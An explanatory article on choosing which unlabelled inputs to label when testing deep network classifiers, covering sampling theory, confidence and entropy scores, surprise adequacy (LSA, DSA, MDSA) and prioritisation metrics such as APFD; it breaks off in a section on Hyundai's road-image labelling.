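# Using uncertainty, confidence and surprise scores to choose which inputs to label when testing deep networks

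## Why must a tester choose which inputs to label?

A deep neural network is a computer model made of many layers of simple numerical units, and its behaviour comes from training on examples. Most research on testing these models concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "malignant" or "benign" for a medical scan. Testers run a classifier on new inputs and compare its predictions with the correct labels. The predictions are usually inexpensive to compute, but labels are often expensive because a person has to supply them, and a tester with thousands of inputs may have money for only a few hundred labels. Without knowing an input's label, a computer can still calculate how much probability the network assigns to its own prediction, or how far the input lies from the training data. Testers use such scores to choose which inputs to label, with mixed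 results.

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes a hospital that plans to adopt a network for sorting MRI images into malignant and benign. A foreign company trained the network on its own data, and the hospital needs to know how well it works on local patients and local scanners. Scans are easy to collect, but labelling one can require a specialist, laboratory tests and even a biopsy. The company's own accuracy figure is a poor substitute for local testing, because accuracy can fall when the data change. *Operational Accuracy Assessment of CNN-Based Image Classifiers* (Guerriero, 2022) cites work by Recht and colleagues in which a broad range of models lost up to 15% on completely new data. Labels are also scarce for models that analyze source code. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and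 Panichella, 2026) notes that checking a prediction about a security hole may require a security analyst.

The hospital's N unlabelled scans are its *pool*: inputs from the setting in which the model will work. A *failure* is an input on which the model's prediction is wrong. Let zᵢ be 1 if the model fails on input i and 0 if it does not. The *error rate* is then the share of the pool on which the model fails,

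θ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_N) / N,

and accuracy is 1 − θ. The *budget* n is the number of inputs the hospital can afford to label, and it is far smaller than N. Machine-learning researchers study the same problem as "active testing". *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) states it for any measure of loss, of which zᵢ is the simplest case, and treats the inputs and their labels as fixed quantities. On that view every scan already has a right answer, and chance enters only through the tester's choice of which scans to look at.

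### What random labels can show

In *simple random sampling*, the simplest method, the tester draws n inputs with equal probability, labels them and reports the share on which the network fails. This is the baseline for every other method.

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) applies random sampling to a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. All 10,000 images in the pool had labels, which showed that the network failed on 95 of them, an error rate of 0.95%. Across 30 random samples of 200 images each, the average sample held 1.90 failures.

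To judge a plan like this, one has to consider all the samples it could have produced. *Bias* is the gap between the average estimate and the true value. Simple random sampling has none, and the experiment agrees: 1.90 failures in 200 is 0.95%. *Variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. For draws with replacement it equals

θ(1 − θ)/n,

which for the digit classifier is 0.0095 × 0.9905 / 200, or about 0.000047. The square root of that is 0.69 percentage points. (Drawing without replacement multiplies the variance by (N − n)/(N − 1), here 0.98, so it hardly matters.) The *root mean squared error*, or RMSE, is the typical distance between estimate and truth, with large misses counting most. Its square is the variance plus the square of the bias, so with zero bias the RMSE is also 0.69 points.

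A plan can also scatter very little and still be far off. In the same experiments Guerriero and his co-authors ran a sampling method that uses the network's confidence to look for failures, and its 200 labels turned up 44.57 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Suppose a tester took the raw share of failures in those samples as the error rate. The estimates would vary by only 0.34 points from run to run, half the scatter of random sampling, but they would centre on 22%. The bias would be about 21 points and so would the RMSE. (The method itself avoids this by reweighting what it finds.)

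An RMSE of 0.69 points looks small, but the quantity to measure is only 0.95%. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result from 200 random labels:

| Failures in the sample | Estimated error rate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 15% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 28% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 27% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 17% |
| 4 or more | 2% or more | 12% |

About one sample in seven makes the classifier look perfect, and one in eight gives a failure rate at least twice the true one. Smaller budgets give worse estimates. Guerriero and colleagues also tried budgets down to 50, and report that 18 of 30 random samples at the low end contained no failures, which gave an estimated accuracy of 100%. This is close to the formula's 62% chance of drawing no failures in 50 labels. Every other sample of 50 contains at least one failure, so its estimated failure rate is at least 2%. No sample of 50 can therefore give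 an estimate close to the true rate of 0.95%, even though the estimates are correct on average.

A random sample with no failures is therefore weak evidence that the error rate is low. If a tester labels 200 random inputs and finds no failures, the error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with 99% confidence that the error rate is below one in a thousand, the tester would have to label about 4,600 random inputs and find no failures.

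Relative to the failure rate θ, the sampling error is largest for the most accurate models. The standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), shrinks as θ falls, but more slowly than θ does, so the relative error, √((1 − θ)/(nθ)), grows. For small θ, the relative error is roughly one over the square root of nθ, the number of failures the tester can expect to see. For the digit classifier, with 1.9 expected failures, it is 72%. For a network that fails on 29.5% of the images in CIFAR-100, which has 100 object classes, 200 random labels give a larger absolute error, 3.2 points, but a relative error of only 11%. To reduce the digit classifier's relative error to 10%, a tester would have to label about 5,100 images, half the pool. Failures can be even rarer in practice. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) includes a proprietary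 classifier that is wrong on 0.44% of 342,035 inputs. A random sample of 200 would include none of its failures about 41% of the time.

The same limit applies when a tester chooses between models. In the 2021 experiments, a second digit network had an error rate of 1.32%, against 0.95% for the first. If a tester labels a separate random sample of 200 inputs for each network, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, three times the actual difference in error rate.

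### Two reasons to test

Whether random labels are a waste depends on the tester's goal. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, separate two goals for software in general. *Debug testing* looks for defects to remove. *Operational testing* assesses how reliable the software already is by running it on the distribution of inputs it will meet in use, so that failures occur at their natural rate. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes this distribution for ordinary software with an *operational profile*, a quantitative account of how people will use a system. With a neural network, the tester can sample from the profile without writing it down, by drawing at random from the pool of field data.

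Testers have long disagreed over these two goals. Cleanroom, a development method built on operational testing, made almost no use of debug testing, and the testing expert Boris Beizer criticized it for leading to false confidence. Frankl and colleagues used simple probabilistic models to compare how reliable a program would be under each approach after programmers had fixed every failure found. Each approach did better in some cases. Sometimes the method that found failures more readily produced the less reliable program, because the failures it found hardly ever occur in use. This problem is less serious when the inputs come from a pool of field data, since each failure in a pool of N inputs adds the same 1/N to the error rate. Even so, some failures may be more useful to repair than others.

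What "repair" means for a network is open to dispute. A programmer can trace a failure to a faulty line of code, but a network has no such line, and Li and colleagues argue that a single failing input hardly helps to debug one. They care about the accuracy estimate. Guerriero and colleagues also want the failures, to use for retraining. For that purpose, a random sample of 200 inputs from the digit pool is very inefficient, because about 198 of the labels confirm correct predictions.

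The goals also call for different stopping rules. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for finding failures. If a label costs c and a discovered failure is worth v, the tester should stop when the estimated chance that the next label reveals a failure drops below c/v. If a label costs 5 dollars and a failure is worth 100, that threshold is 1 in 20. In the paper's experiments, this rule found 65–84% of the failures with 9–31% of the labelling budget. The rule doesn't suit a tester who needs the error rate to decide on a release or compare two models. A long run of correct predictions helps estimate that rate, so this tester should stop when the estimate is precise enough.

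A score that works well for finding failures may not be the best one for estimating accuracy. When Asgari and colleagues tested selection methods on 17 code models, measures of a model's uncertainty worked well for finding failures early, while measures built on its internal representations were more robust for estimating accuracy.

### Where auxiliary variables come from

Survey statisticians faced the estimation problem long before anyone tested software. They had a large population, a quantity that was hard to observe, and related facts already on record. According to the survey statistician Ken Brewer, Laplace had estimated the population of France by September 1802 from a sample of communes, the country's small administrative districts. Auerbach (2021), in *Ratio estimation*, reports that Laplace relied on the number of births, which was already recorded, while counting people was slow.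 Laplace could calculate the number of inhabitants per birth in the sampled communes, then multiply it by the number of births in the whole country to estimate the population.

Births are the *auxiliary variable* in this calculation. *Comments on “Jean-Claude Deville’s contributions to survey theory and official statistics”* (Särndal, 2024) describes the important case as one in which the auxiliary variable's values are known for every unit in the population, and statisticians think it is related to the variable they want to estimate. The method does not require this relation to be exact. The Scandinavian countries, with their population registers, became testing grounds for it.

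An example with invented numbers shows why a related variable helps. Suppose a score picks out 500 suspicious images from the digit pool, and these contain 80 of the pool's 95 failures, leaving 15 among the other 9,500 images. The variance of zᵢ over the whole pool is 0.0094, part of it between the two groups and the rest within them. A tester who samples each group separately and weights the results by group size is left with only the within-group part, 0.0082. That gain is modest, but the tester can also give the suspicious group, where outcomes vary more, more than its proportional share of the labels. With about 65 of the 200 labels in that group, the standard error is 0.40 points, compared with 0.69 under simple random sampling, which would need about three times as many labels to match it. Li and colleagues point out that in the ideal case, where the score determines every outcome,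 no variance would remain.

The tools for this come from decades-old work on survey sampling. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, Jerzy Neyman laid the foundations of sampling with known probabilities in 1934 and showed how to divide a sample among groups, or strata, to get the most precision (Tchuprow had derived the same rule in 1923). In 1943 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz of the US Census Bureau developed the theory of drawing clusters of units with probability proportional to their size. Their later note, *On the Determination of Optimum Probabilities in Sampling* (Hansen and Hurwitz, 1949), gives a method for finding the probabilities that minimise variance at a fixed cost.

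Operational testing treats a software test campaign as a survey. Test inputs are drawn at random from the inputs expected in use, which form the population, and failure is the variable of interest. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) traces how this approach developed. Reliability engineers began with simple random draws from the operational profile, then adapted the choice of tests as results came in, and later adopted stratified sampling and unequal selection probabilities. In 2019, Li and colleagues were the first to use sampling to estimate the accuracy of deep networks in operation. Deep networks are unusually well suited to sampling because they yield auxiliary variables as a by-product. A network's confidence, or the distance between an input's internal activations and those of the training data, is available for the entire pool before anyone labels an input. These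 scores are assumed to be related to failure, and Guerriero and colleagues say that the quality of the estimates depends on how far that assumption holds.

### Where a score can enter

A tester who only wants to find failures can rank the pool by score and label the n most suspicious inputs. The tester can't reliably estimate the error rate from these labels alone, because the rest of the pool had no chance of being selected.

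The tester can instead use a score to guide a random draw. The tester may use it to form strata, as in the example of the 500 suspicious images, or to give each input its own selection probability, so that a low-confidence image is, say, ten times as likely to be drawn as a high-confidence one. Both methods put more labels where failures are likely. The tester must then correct for the uneven draw when computing the error rate, which is possible because the tester set the probabilities.

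The tester can also use the score after labelling, as Laplace used births. Suppose 5% of the inputs in a pool have low confidence. A random sample of 200 should contain about ten of them, but might by chance contain only four. If low-confidence inputs fail more often, the share of failures in that sample is probably too low, and the tester can adjust it upwards. Survey statisticians developed a general version of this method from the 1970s on. They predict the outcome for every unit in the population, then use the labelled sample to correct the predictions' average error. Särndal stresses that an estimate of this kind is "assisted by the model but not dependent on its 'truth'". In large samples, a poor prediction model makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

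## What do confidence, uncertainty and surprise scores measure?

Most of the scores are either output scores, which summarise the probabilities a network assigns to the classes, or surprise scores, which compare the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data.

### Scores from the class probabilities

A classifier first computes a raw number for each class, the *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities with a function called *softmax*. With K classes and logits v₁ to v_K, class k gets the probability

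pₖ = exp(vₖ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_K)).

The probabilities add up to 1, and the network predicts the class with the largest one. Suppose a network sorts animal photographs into four classes and produces these invented outputs for two of them:

| Photograph | Cat | Dog | Fox | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

*Confidence* is the largest probability the network assigns to any class. Testers often use 1 − confidence so that a higher number means a more suspicious input. *Margin* is the gap between the two largest probabilities. A small margin means a slight change to the input could change the prediction. *Entropy*, from information theory, equals −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K), where p₁ to p_K are the probabilities of the K classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable.

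*DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a fourth score, 1 − (p₁² + … + p_K²). This is the chance that two classes, each drawn independently according to the network's probabilities, will differ. For photograph A, the two draws agree with probability 0.50² + 0.46² + 0.02² + 0.02², or about 0.46, so the score is about 0.54.

| Score | Photograph A | Photograph B | More suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
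| Confidence | 0.50 | 0.55 | A |
| Margin | 0.04 | 0.40 | A |
| Entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.86 | 1.18 | B |
| DeepGini | 0.54 | 0.63 | B |

The scores rank the two photographs differently because the outputs are uncertain in different ways. For photograph A, cat and dog have almost the same probability, and margin is most sensitive to such ties. For photograph B, cat has a clear lead, but three other classes share the rest of the probability, which raises entropy and DeepGini.

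Such disagreements may be uncommon. In the example Feng and colleagues use to illustrate DeepGini, which has four inputs and three classes, all four scores rank the inputs in the same order. They considered entropy almost equivalent to DeepGini but preferred DeepGini because it needs no logarithms. They also proved that DeepGini has a single maximum, where all classes are equally probable. But Weiss and Tonella (2022) point out in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* that 1 − confidence has the same property, so this property is no reason to prefer DeepGini.

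With only two classes, all four scores always rank inputs in the same order, because the larger probability determines the smaller one and each score rises or falls with the larger. When Weiss and Tonella ranked film reviews that a network had classified as positive or negative, the four scores gave identical results.

### Calibration

A confidence of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a correct prediction only if the network is *calibrated*, which requires that it correctly classify 90% of the inputs with confidence 0.9, and likewise at every other level. If the network were perfectly calibrated on the pool, the tester could find the error rate θ without any labels by averaging 1 − confidence over the N inputs.

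Researchers commonly measure departure from this ideal with the *expected calibration error*. They group inputs by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. Suppose 10,000 inputs fall into two groups. The first has 8,000 inputs, with an average confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.97. The second has 2,000 inputs, with an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.70. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 3.6 percentage points. If we estimate the error rate by averaging 1 − confidence over all the inputs, we get 4.8%, but the true rate is 8.4%.

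This overconfidence was known by 2017. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that newer architectures and training methods had made calibration worse even as they reduced classification errors. Its remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and lowers confidence. Developers choose the T that makes the correct labels of a held-out set most probable. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) uses temperature scaling as its main benchmark.

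Dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which class comes first, so temperature scaling leaves the model's accuracy as it was. It can, however, change which inputs look most suspicious. With T = 2, the confidence for photograph A falls from 0.50 to 0.42, and for photograph B from 0.55 to 0.39. Photograph B now has the lower confidence. Two networks that make exactly the same predictions can therefore send a tester to different inputs. (With two classes the order by confidence can't change.)

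Temperature scaling also needs labels, and these usually come from the developer's data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. If a hospital's scanners differ from the developer's, a temperature that suited the developer's scans may not suit the hospital's. The hospital could fit a new temperature to its own scans, but it would have to pay to have them labelled.

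### Several predictions for the same input

Some scores use several predictions for each input to estimate how much the answer would change if training had turned out slightly differently. A single softmax output doesn't measure this because it reflects only how one set of learned weights divides the probability among the classes.

*Monte Carlo dropout* gets many predictions for the same input from a single network. Many networks use dropout during training, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off for prediction, but here the tester leaves it on and runs the input many times, each time with different neurons switched off. Weiss and Tonella used 200 runs and scored each input by its *variation ratio*, the share of runs that do not produce the most common prediction. If 150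 of 200 runs give "cat", the variation ratio is 0.25. They consider the method's theoretical basis much stronger than that of a single softmax output. More runs give a finer score but take longer, and *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) compares 10 runs with 100 to assess this trade-off.

An *ensemble* consists of several networks trained separately for the same task, often from different random starting points. The tester can average their probabilities and calculate the entropy of the average, but this doesn't show whether the networks disagree. Suppose two networks classify an image as cat or dog. If one gives cat a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if both gave 0.5. The entropy of the average is 0.69 in both cases. To tell them apart, the tester can subtract the average entropy of the individual outputs from this value.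 The result is 0.37 when the networks disagree and zero when both give 0.5.

Ensembles are awkward for testing because the tester wants to know where one particular network fails, and the other members have failures of their own. Disagreement among the members can reveal difficult inputs, but not a mistake they all share.

### Activation traces

Surprise scores measure how much an input differs from the training data, based on the idea that a network is more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2018) introduced two such scores, LSA and DSA. Both compare inputs by the activity they produce inside the network, because two images with very different pixels may produce similar activity.

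Each neuron produces a number when the network processes an input. An *activation trace* is the list of these numbers for a chosen set of neurons, usually those in one layer. The trace from a layer with 100 neurons is a point in a 100-dimensional space. The tester runs the training data through the network once, saves the traces, and compares the trace of each new input with the saved ones.

How well surprise scores detect unusual inputs can depend heavily on the layer used to compute them. Kim and colleagues tested this with *adversarial examples*, images with small alterations designed to make a network fail. They measured how well surprise in each layer of a digit classifier separated these images from ordinary ones, with 100% being perfect separation and 50% being chance. For one type of attack, LSA reached 99.6% in an earlier layer but only 38% in the last hidden layer, where the altered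 images tended to be less surprising than ordinary digits. DSA stayed above 99% in every layer for the same attack. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, DSA tended to work better in deeper layers, while LSA showed no such pattern. Testers therefore have no general rule for choosing a layer for LSA, and need known failures or altered images to compare layers.

### LSA: how rare is the trace?

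LSA estimates how densely the training traces fill the space around a new input's trace. It uses *kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell-shaped hill on every training trace and averages the heights of all the hills at the new point. If α(x) is the trace of input x, and x₁ to x_m are the training inputs, the estimated density is

f(x) = [K(α(x) − α(x₁)) + … + K(α(x) − α(x_m))] / m,

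where K gives the height of a hill at a certain distance from its centre. The score is then LSA(x) = −log f(x), so a low density gives a high surprise.

For example, suppose one neuron has the values 1, 2 and 3 on three training inputs, and each hill is a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. A new input with the value 2 has a density of 0.294 and an LSA of 1.22, while one with the value 5 has a density of 0.0195 and an LSA of 3.94. The densities differ by a factor of about 15, but the LSAs differ by only 2.7 because LSA uses the logarithm of the density.

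Kim and colleagues make two adjustments to handle real layers. First, they discard neurons whose values hardly vary over the training data (variance below 0.00001 by default), because these neurons add computation but little information. Even then, they could not compute LSA over all the neurons of a network, because the calculation lost too much numerical precision. Second, for classifiers, they compare the new input only with training inputs that the network assigns to the same class. An image that the network labels "cat" may look ordinary among all the training images but very odd among those labelled "cat".

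The tester must also choose the width of the hills, called the *bandwidth*. Narrow hills leave gaps between training traces, and wide ones blur the differences between common and rare regions. Kim and colleagues set the bandwidth with Scott's rule, a standard formula.

Later software still has the precision problem. Weiss and Tonella changed the calculation slightly to prevent most crashes, and their program returns a surprise of 0 in the rare cases that still fail. A tester who uses it should check for these zeros, because they could make an input look ordinary when the program failed to score it.

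### DSA: is the trace close to another class?

DSA uses distances between individual traces, and it applies only to classifiers. Kim and colleagues define it in three steps. The tester finds the training input with the same predicted class whose trace lies closest to the new input, and records the distance between them, distₐ. Starting from that training input, the tester then finds the closest training trace of any other class and records this second distance, dist_b. The score is

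DSA = distₐ / dist_b.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so each trace is a point in a plane. In the training data, two cats have traces at (0, 0) and (0, 3), and two dogs have traces at (5, 0) and (6, 2). A new photograph has its trace at (3, 0), and the network predicts "cat". The nearest cat is at (0, 0), 3 units away. The dog nearest to *that cat* is at (5, 0), 5 units away from it, so DSA is 3/5, or 0.60. Dividing by the second distance adjusts for how far apart the classes are. The same distance of 3 units would be more surprising if the nearest dog were only 4 units from the cat.

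Several later papers define the second distance differently. Guerriero and colleagues, in their work on DeepSample, measure it from the new input itself to the nearest training input of another class, as do Asgari and colleagues in their 2026 study of code models. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, keep the original definition. The two versions can give very different results:

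| Trace of new input, predicted "cat" | Original DSA | DSA with second distance measured from the input |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/2 = 1.50 |
| (−3, 0) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| (−300, 0) | 300/5 = 60 | 300/305 = 0.98 |

The first two inputs are equally far from the nearest cat, but one lies towards the dogs and the other away from them. The original score is the same for both, which fits poorly with the original paper's rationale that inputs near a boundary between classes are more surprising. The later version scores them differently, and it exceeds 1 exactly when the nearest training trace belongs to a class other than the predicted one.

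The third input is far from everything in the training data. Its original score is very large, while its score under the later version is close to 1, because the nearest cat and the nearest dog are almost equally far away. The original is therefore better at flagging inputs unlike any training data, and the later version is better at flagging inputs on the wrong side of a boundary. Different papers may use the name "DSA" for different scores. The formula in a paper may also differ from what its program calculates, so a tester who wants to reproduce a result should check the code.

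### MDSA: a faster measure of distance

To compute LSA, a program must compare each new trace with every stored training trace of its class. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, found this too slow for a network at Hyundai that labels every pixel of a road scene as lane, vehicle, road and so on. They replaced the stored traces for each class with two summaries: the mean trace μ, and the covariance matrix S, which records how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. Mahalanobis distance-based surprise adequacy, or MDSA, measures the distance from the mean in units of the usual variation:

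MDSA(x) = √[(α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ)].

Suppose two uncorrelated neurons both have a mean of 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 3. A trace that is 3 units from the mean along the first neuron has an MDSA of 3. The same distance along the second neuron gives an MDSA of 1, because variation of that size is normal for that neuron.

In the Hyundai study, MDSA processed 54,980 pixels per second and LSA processed 249. They ranked inputs almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.98 for every type of object. They may agree less elsewhere, because MDSA assumes that the traces of a class form a single cloud around their mean. If cats photographed from the left and from the right form two separate clouds, the mean falls in the empty space between them. A trace at that point would have a high LSA, because no cat in the training data resembles it, but its MDSA would be zero. Weiss and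 Tonella include versions that address this by first dividing the training traces into clusters.

Papers also differ on the formula for MDSA. Asgari and colleagues (2026) leave out the square root. This doesn't change which inputs a tester selects by ranking them and taking the top n. But if selection probabilities are proportional to the score, an input with three times the distance becomes nine times as likely to be drawn, instead of three times.

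### Models that predict a number

Some networks predict a quantity, such as a steering angle, and output no class probabilities. Confidence, margin, entropy and DeepGini therefore do not apply to them, and neither does DSA, which requires classes. LSA still works because it requires only the density of training traces.

For image inputs, Guerriero and colleagues add a score from an *autoencoder*, a separate network that compresses an image into a short code and then tries to rebuild the image from that code. It learns to rebuild images like those in its training data and usually does worse on unfamiliar ones. The score is the *reconstruction error*, the squared difference between the original and rebuilt values, averaged over all pixels and colour channels. They use two types of autoencoder, a simple one with a single hidden layer and a *variational* one, which encodes each image as a probability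 distribution.

Reconstruction error does not depend on the network under test. If a tester compares two steering models on the same pool, each image gets the same score for both, even if only one model fails on it. The tester can use the score to find unusual images, but not to find the weaknesses of a particular model.

### From a score to a selection probability

A tester who draws inputs with probability proportional to a score needs positive scores, but some, such as LSA, can be negative. LSA is negative wherever the estimated density is above 1. Guerriero and colleagues use 1 − confidence, and for classifiers they rescale LSA and DSA so that the lowest value in the pool becomes 0 and the highest 1.

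This rescaling keeps the order but can change the probabilities drastically. For example, three inputs with LSA values of 10, 20 and 2,000 get rescaled scores of 0, 0.005 and 1. The extreme input gets nearly all the probability, and the least surprising input can't be drawn. Adding a small constant to every score would give each input some chance of selection.

### What each score requires

The hospital in the earlier example bought its network from a foreign company. It can calculate every output score if the company's software reports a probability for each class, but none if the software reports only "malignant" or "benign". LSA, DSA and MDSA require the activations of a hidden layer and either the training data or traces derived from it. The company may be unwilling or legally unable to share patients' scans. MDSA is the easiest of the three to accommodate because the company could supply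 a mean and a covariance matrix for each class instead of the scans.

Weiss and Tonella timed how long it took to score and rank a full test set of handwritten digits:

| Score | What the tester needs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, margin, entropy, DeepGini | Class probabilities | 1 second |
| MDSA | Hidden layer; mean and covariance of training traces | 60 seconds |
| LSA | Hidden layer; training traces | 152 seconds |
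| Monte Carlo dropout, 200 runs | Network with dropout that the tester can switch on | 221 seconds |
| DSA | Hidden layer; training traces and predicted classes | 1,060 seconds |

Even the slowest score took under 18 minutes, which is short compared with the time it takes to label a few hundred medical scans. Running time becomes a problem with larger data sets. DSA compares every new input with every training input, so ten times as much training data takes about ten times as long. A program that processes many inputs at once can also run out of memory. Weiss and Tonella estimate that DSA on the digit data, with eight parallel threads and batches of 32 inputs, could need more than 98 gigabytes in the worst case.

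Weiss and colleagues had already found ways to compute surprise scores faster. They rewrote the original program without changing what it calculates, which cut the time to compute DSA for 10,000 digits from 132 seconds to 4 on a desktop computer. (These times exclude preparing the training traces, so they are not comparable with the table.) They also tried using only part of the training data. With a random third of it, DSA was less than one percentage point worse at detecting adversarial images. LSA lost somewhat more, but still performed well with half the data. For DSA, they tested two more elaborate ways to choose the training inputs, one that avoided outliers and one that avoided near-duplicates, but neither was clearly better than random choice.

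LSA's performance also varies with the random elements of training. In these experiments, Weiss and colleagues trained the same digit network 100 times, changing only those elements. LSA's ability to detect adversarial images ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. DSA varied less. The researchers recommend averaging LSA over several independently trained networks, which a hospital with only one finished network could not do. These results come from one simple data set and concern altered images, so the size of the effect on finding ordinary failures could be different.

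### Language models used as classifiers

Developers can fine-tune a language model for classification by training it further on labelled examples. The model then produces a probability for each class, so the output scores apply unchanged. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) used confidence and entropy to test DistilBERT, a small language model fine-tuned to classify text as positive or negative.

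With two classes, confidence and entropy rank the texts identically but give them different chances of being drawn in a random sample. If selection is proportional to 1 − confidence, a text on which the model is undecided, with confidence 0.50, is 50 times as likely to be drawn as one with confidence 0.99. If selection is proportional to entropy, it is only about 12 times as likely. Entropy therefore spreads the labels more evenly, and an experiment can give different results depending on which score it uses.

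Surprise scores can also be calculated for language models, using the model's hidden activations as the trace. In a 2026 study of code models, Asgari and colleagues calculated LSA, DSA, MDSA and the four output scores for models with up to several billion parameters. They left out measures based on *attention*, the mechanism these models use to relate different parts of a text. Such measures require choices about layers and components that don't correspond neatly across model types.

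Some of Asgari and colleagues' models could assign several labels to one piece of code, such as two different kinds of maintenance problem. Each label then has its own probability between 0 and 1, and the probabilities need not add up to 1. To calculate scores for these models, Asgari and colleagues treat the most probable label as the predicted class. The formulas can still be used, but their meaning changes. Suppose a model gives three labels the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The first two labels both have high probabilities, yet the margin is zero, which normally marks the most doubtful prediction. The unchanged DeepGini formula gives −0.63, which can't be the probability that two draws disagree. Calculating uncertainty separately for each label and then combining the results would be more natural for such models.

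Generated text is harder still. Asgari and colleagues excluded it because the output is a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) instead of a single label. A model assigns a probability to each token, and multiplying these gives a probability for the whole answer, but the product shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a probability of only 0.13. The same content can also be worded in different ways, so a low probability for one wording does not mean the content is doubtful.

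## How well do the scores find failures?

A tester who wants to find failures can sort the pool by score, most suspicious input first, and label from the top until the budget runs out. Software engineers call this *test prioritisation*. They first used it for ordinary programs, running the tests most likely to fail before the others. Researchers evaluate a score on a data set that already has labels. They sort the inputs without using the labels, then check how early the failures appear.

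### Measuring a ranking

Suppose a network fails on three of the ten inputs in a pool. A tester sorts the inputs by 1 − confidence, highest first, and the failures land in positions 1, 3 and 6. If the tester can label only three inputs, labeling the first three finds two failures. Labeling three at random would find 0.9 on average.

This count changes with the budget, so researchers often summarise the whole ranking with the *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD. If the M failures in a pool of N inputs have positions r₁ to r_M, then

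APFD = 1 − (r₁ + … + r_M) / (N × M) + 1 / (2N).

In the example this is 1 − 10/30 + 1/20, or 0.72. A random order gives 0.5 on average. A perfect ranking gives 1 − θ/2, where θ is the error rate. This is less than 1 because the failures can't all be in first place. The worst ranking gives θ/2.

Feng and colleagues rescale APFD so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. The example then scores 0.81, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen failure ranks above a randomly chosen correct prediction (17 of the 21 possible pairs). Other papers use the *ratio of area under curve*, or RAUC, which is the area under the curve of failures found against labels used, divided by the area for a perfect ranking.

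| Ranking | Positions of failures | APFD | Rescaled APFD | RAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1, 2, 3 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| Example | 1, 3, 6 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Random (average) | any | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Worst | 8, 9, 10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.22 |

The same ranking can therefore score 0.72 in one paper and 0.85 in another. RAUC needs the most care because a random order scores about 1/(2 − θ) in a large pool, which rises with the error rate θ. For a network that fails on 45% of its inputs, a random order scores 0.65.

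All three measures cover the entire ranking, but a tester who can label only a few hundred inputs uses just the top of it. If the failures were in positions 2, 3 and 5, APFD would still be 0.72, but a tester who could label only one input would find none of them. Some papers therefore also report RAUC for only the first 500 labels.

### DeepGini against coverage

Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini mainly with coverage methods. For ordinary software, coverage measures how much of the code a set of tests runs. *Neuron coverage* applies the idea to networks, for example by counting the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. A tester then prioritizes inputs that activate many neurons, or neurons that no earlier input activated.

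Feng and colleagues compared DeepGini with coverage methods on four image datasets, using two networks for each. Their detailed results are for LeNet-5, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. DeepGini reached a rescaled APFD of 0.984 in under half a second, while the best coverage method reached 0.658. One kind of neuron coverage scored 0.023, far worse than a random order, and another took more than nine hours.

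The 0.658 came from *surprise coverage*, which divides the range of LSA or DSA values into 1,000 equal intervals and gives priority to inputs that fall in an interval no earlier input has filled. It does not rank inputs by surprise, so it may pick an ordinary image right after a very surprising one because the ordinary image's interval is still empty. With LSA, 220 of the 10,000 digits filled every interval that any digit could fill, and the method had no basis for ordering the rest. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well surprise itself finds failures. Feng and colleagues also left out plain confidence, so they could not tell whether DeepGini's formula was any better than the largest softmax probability.

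### Surprise at Hyundai

Working with Hyundai, Kim and colleagues ranked road images by raw surprise to find out which ones the company could safely leave unlabelled. Labelling an image means colouring in every region by hand. They estimated that this costs roughly 300 to 600 dollars per second of video, based on a commercial labelling service's public prices.

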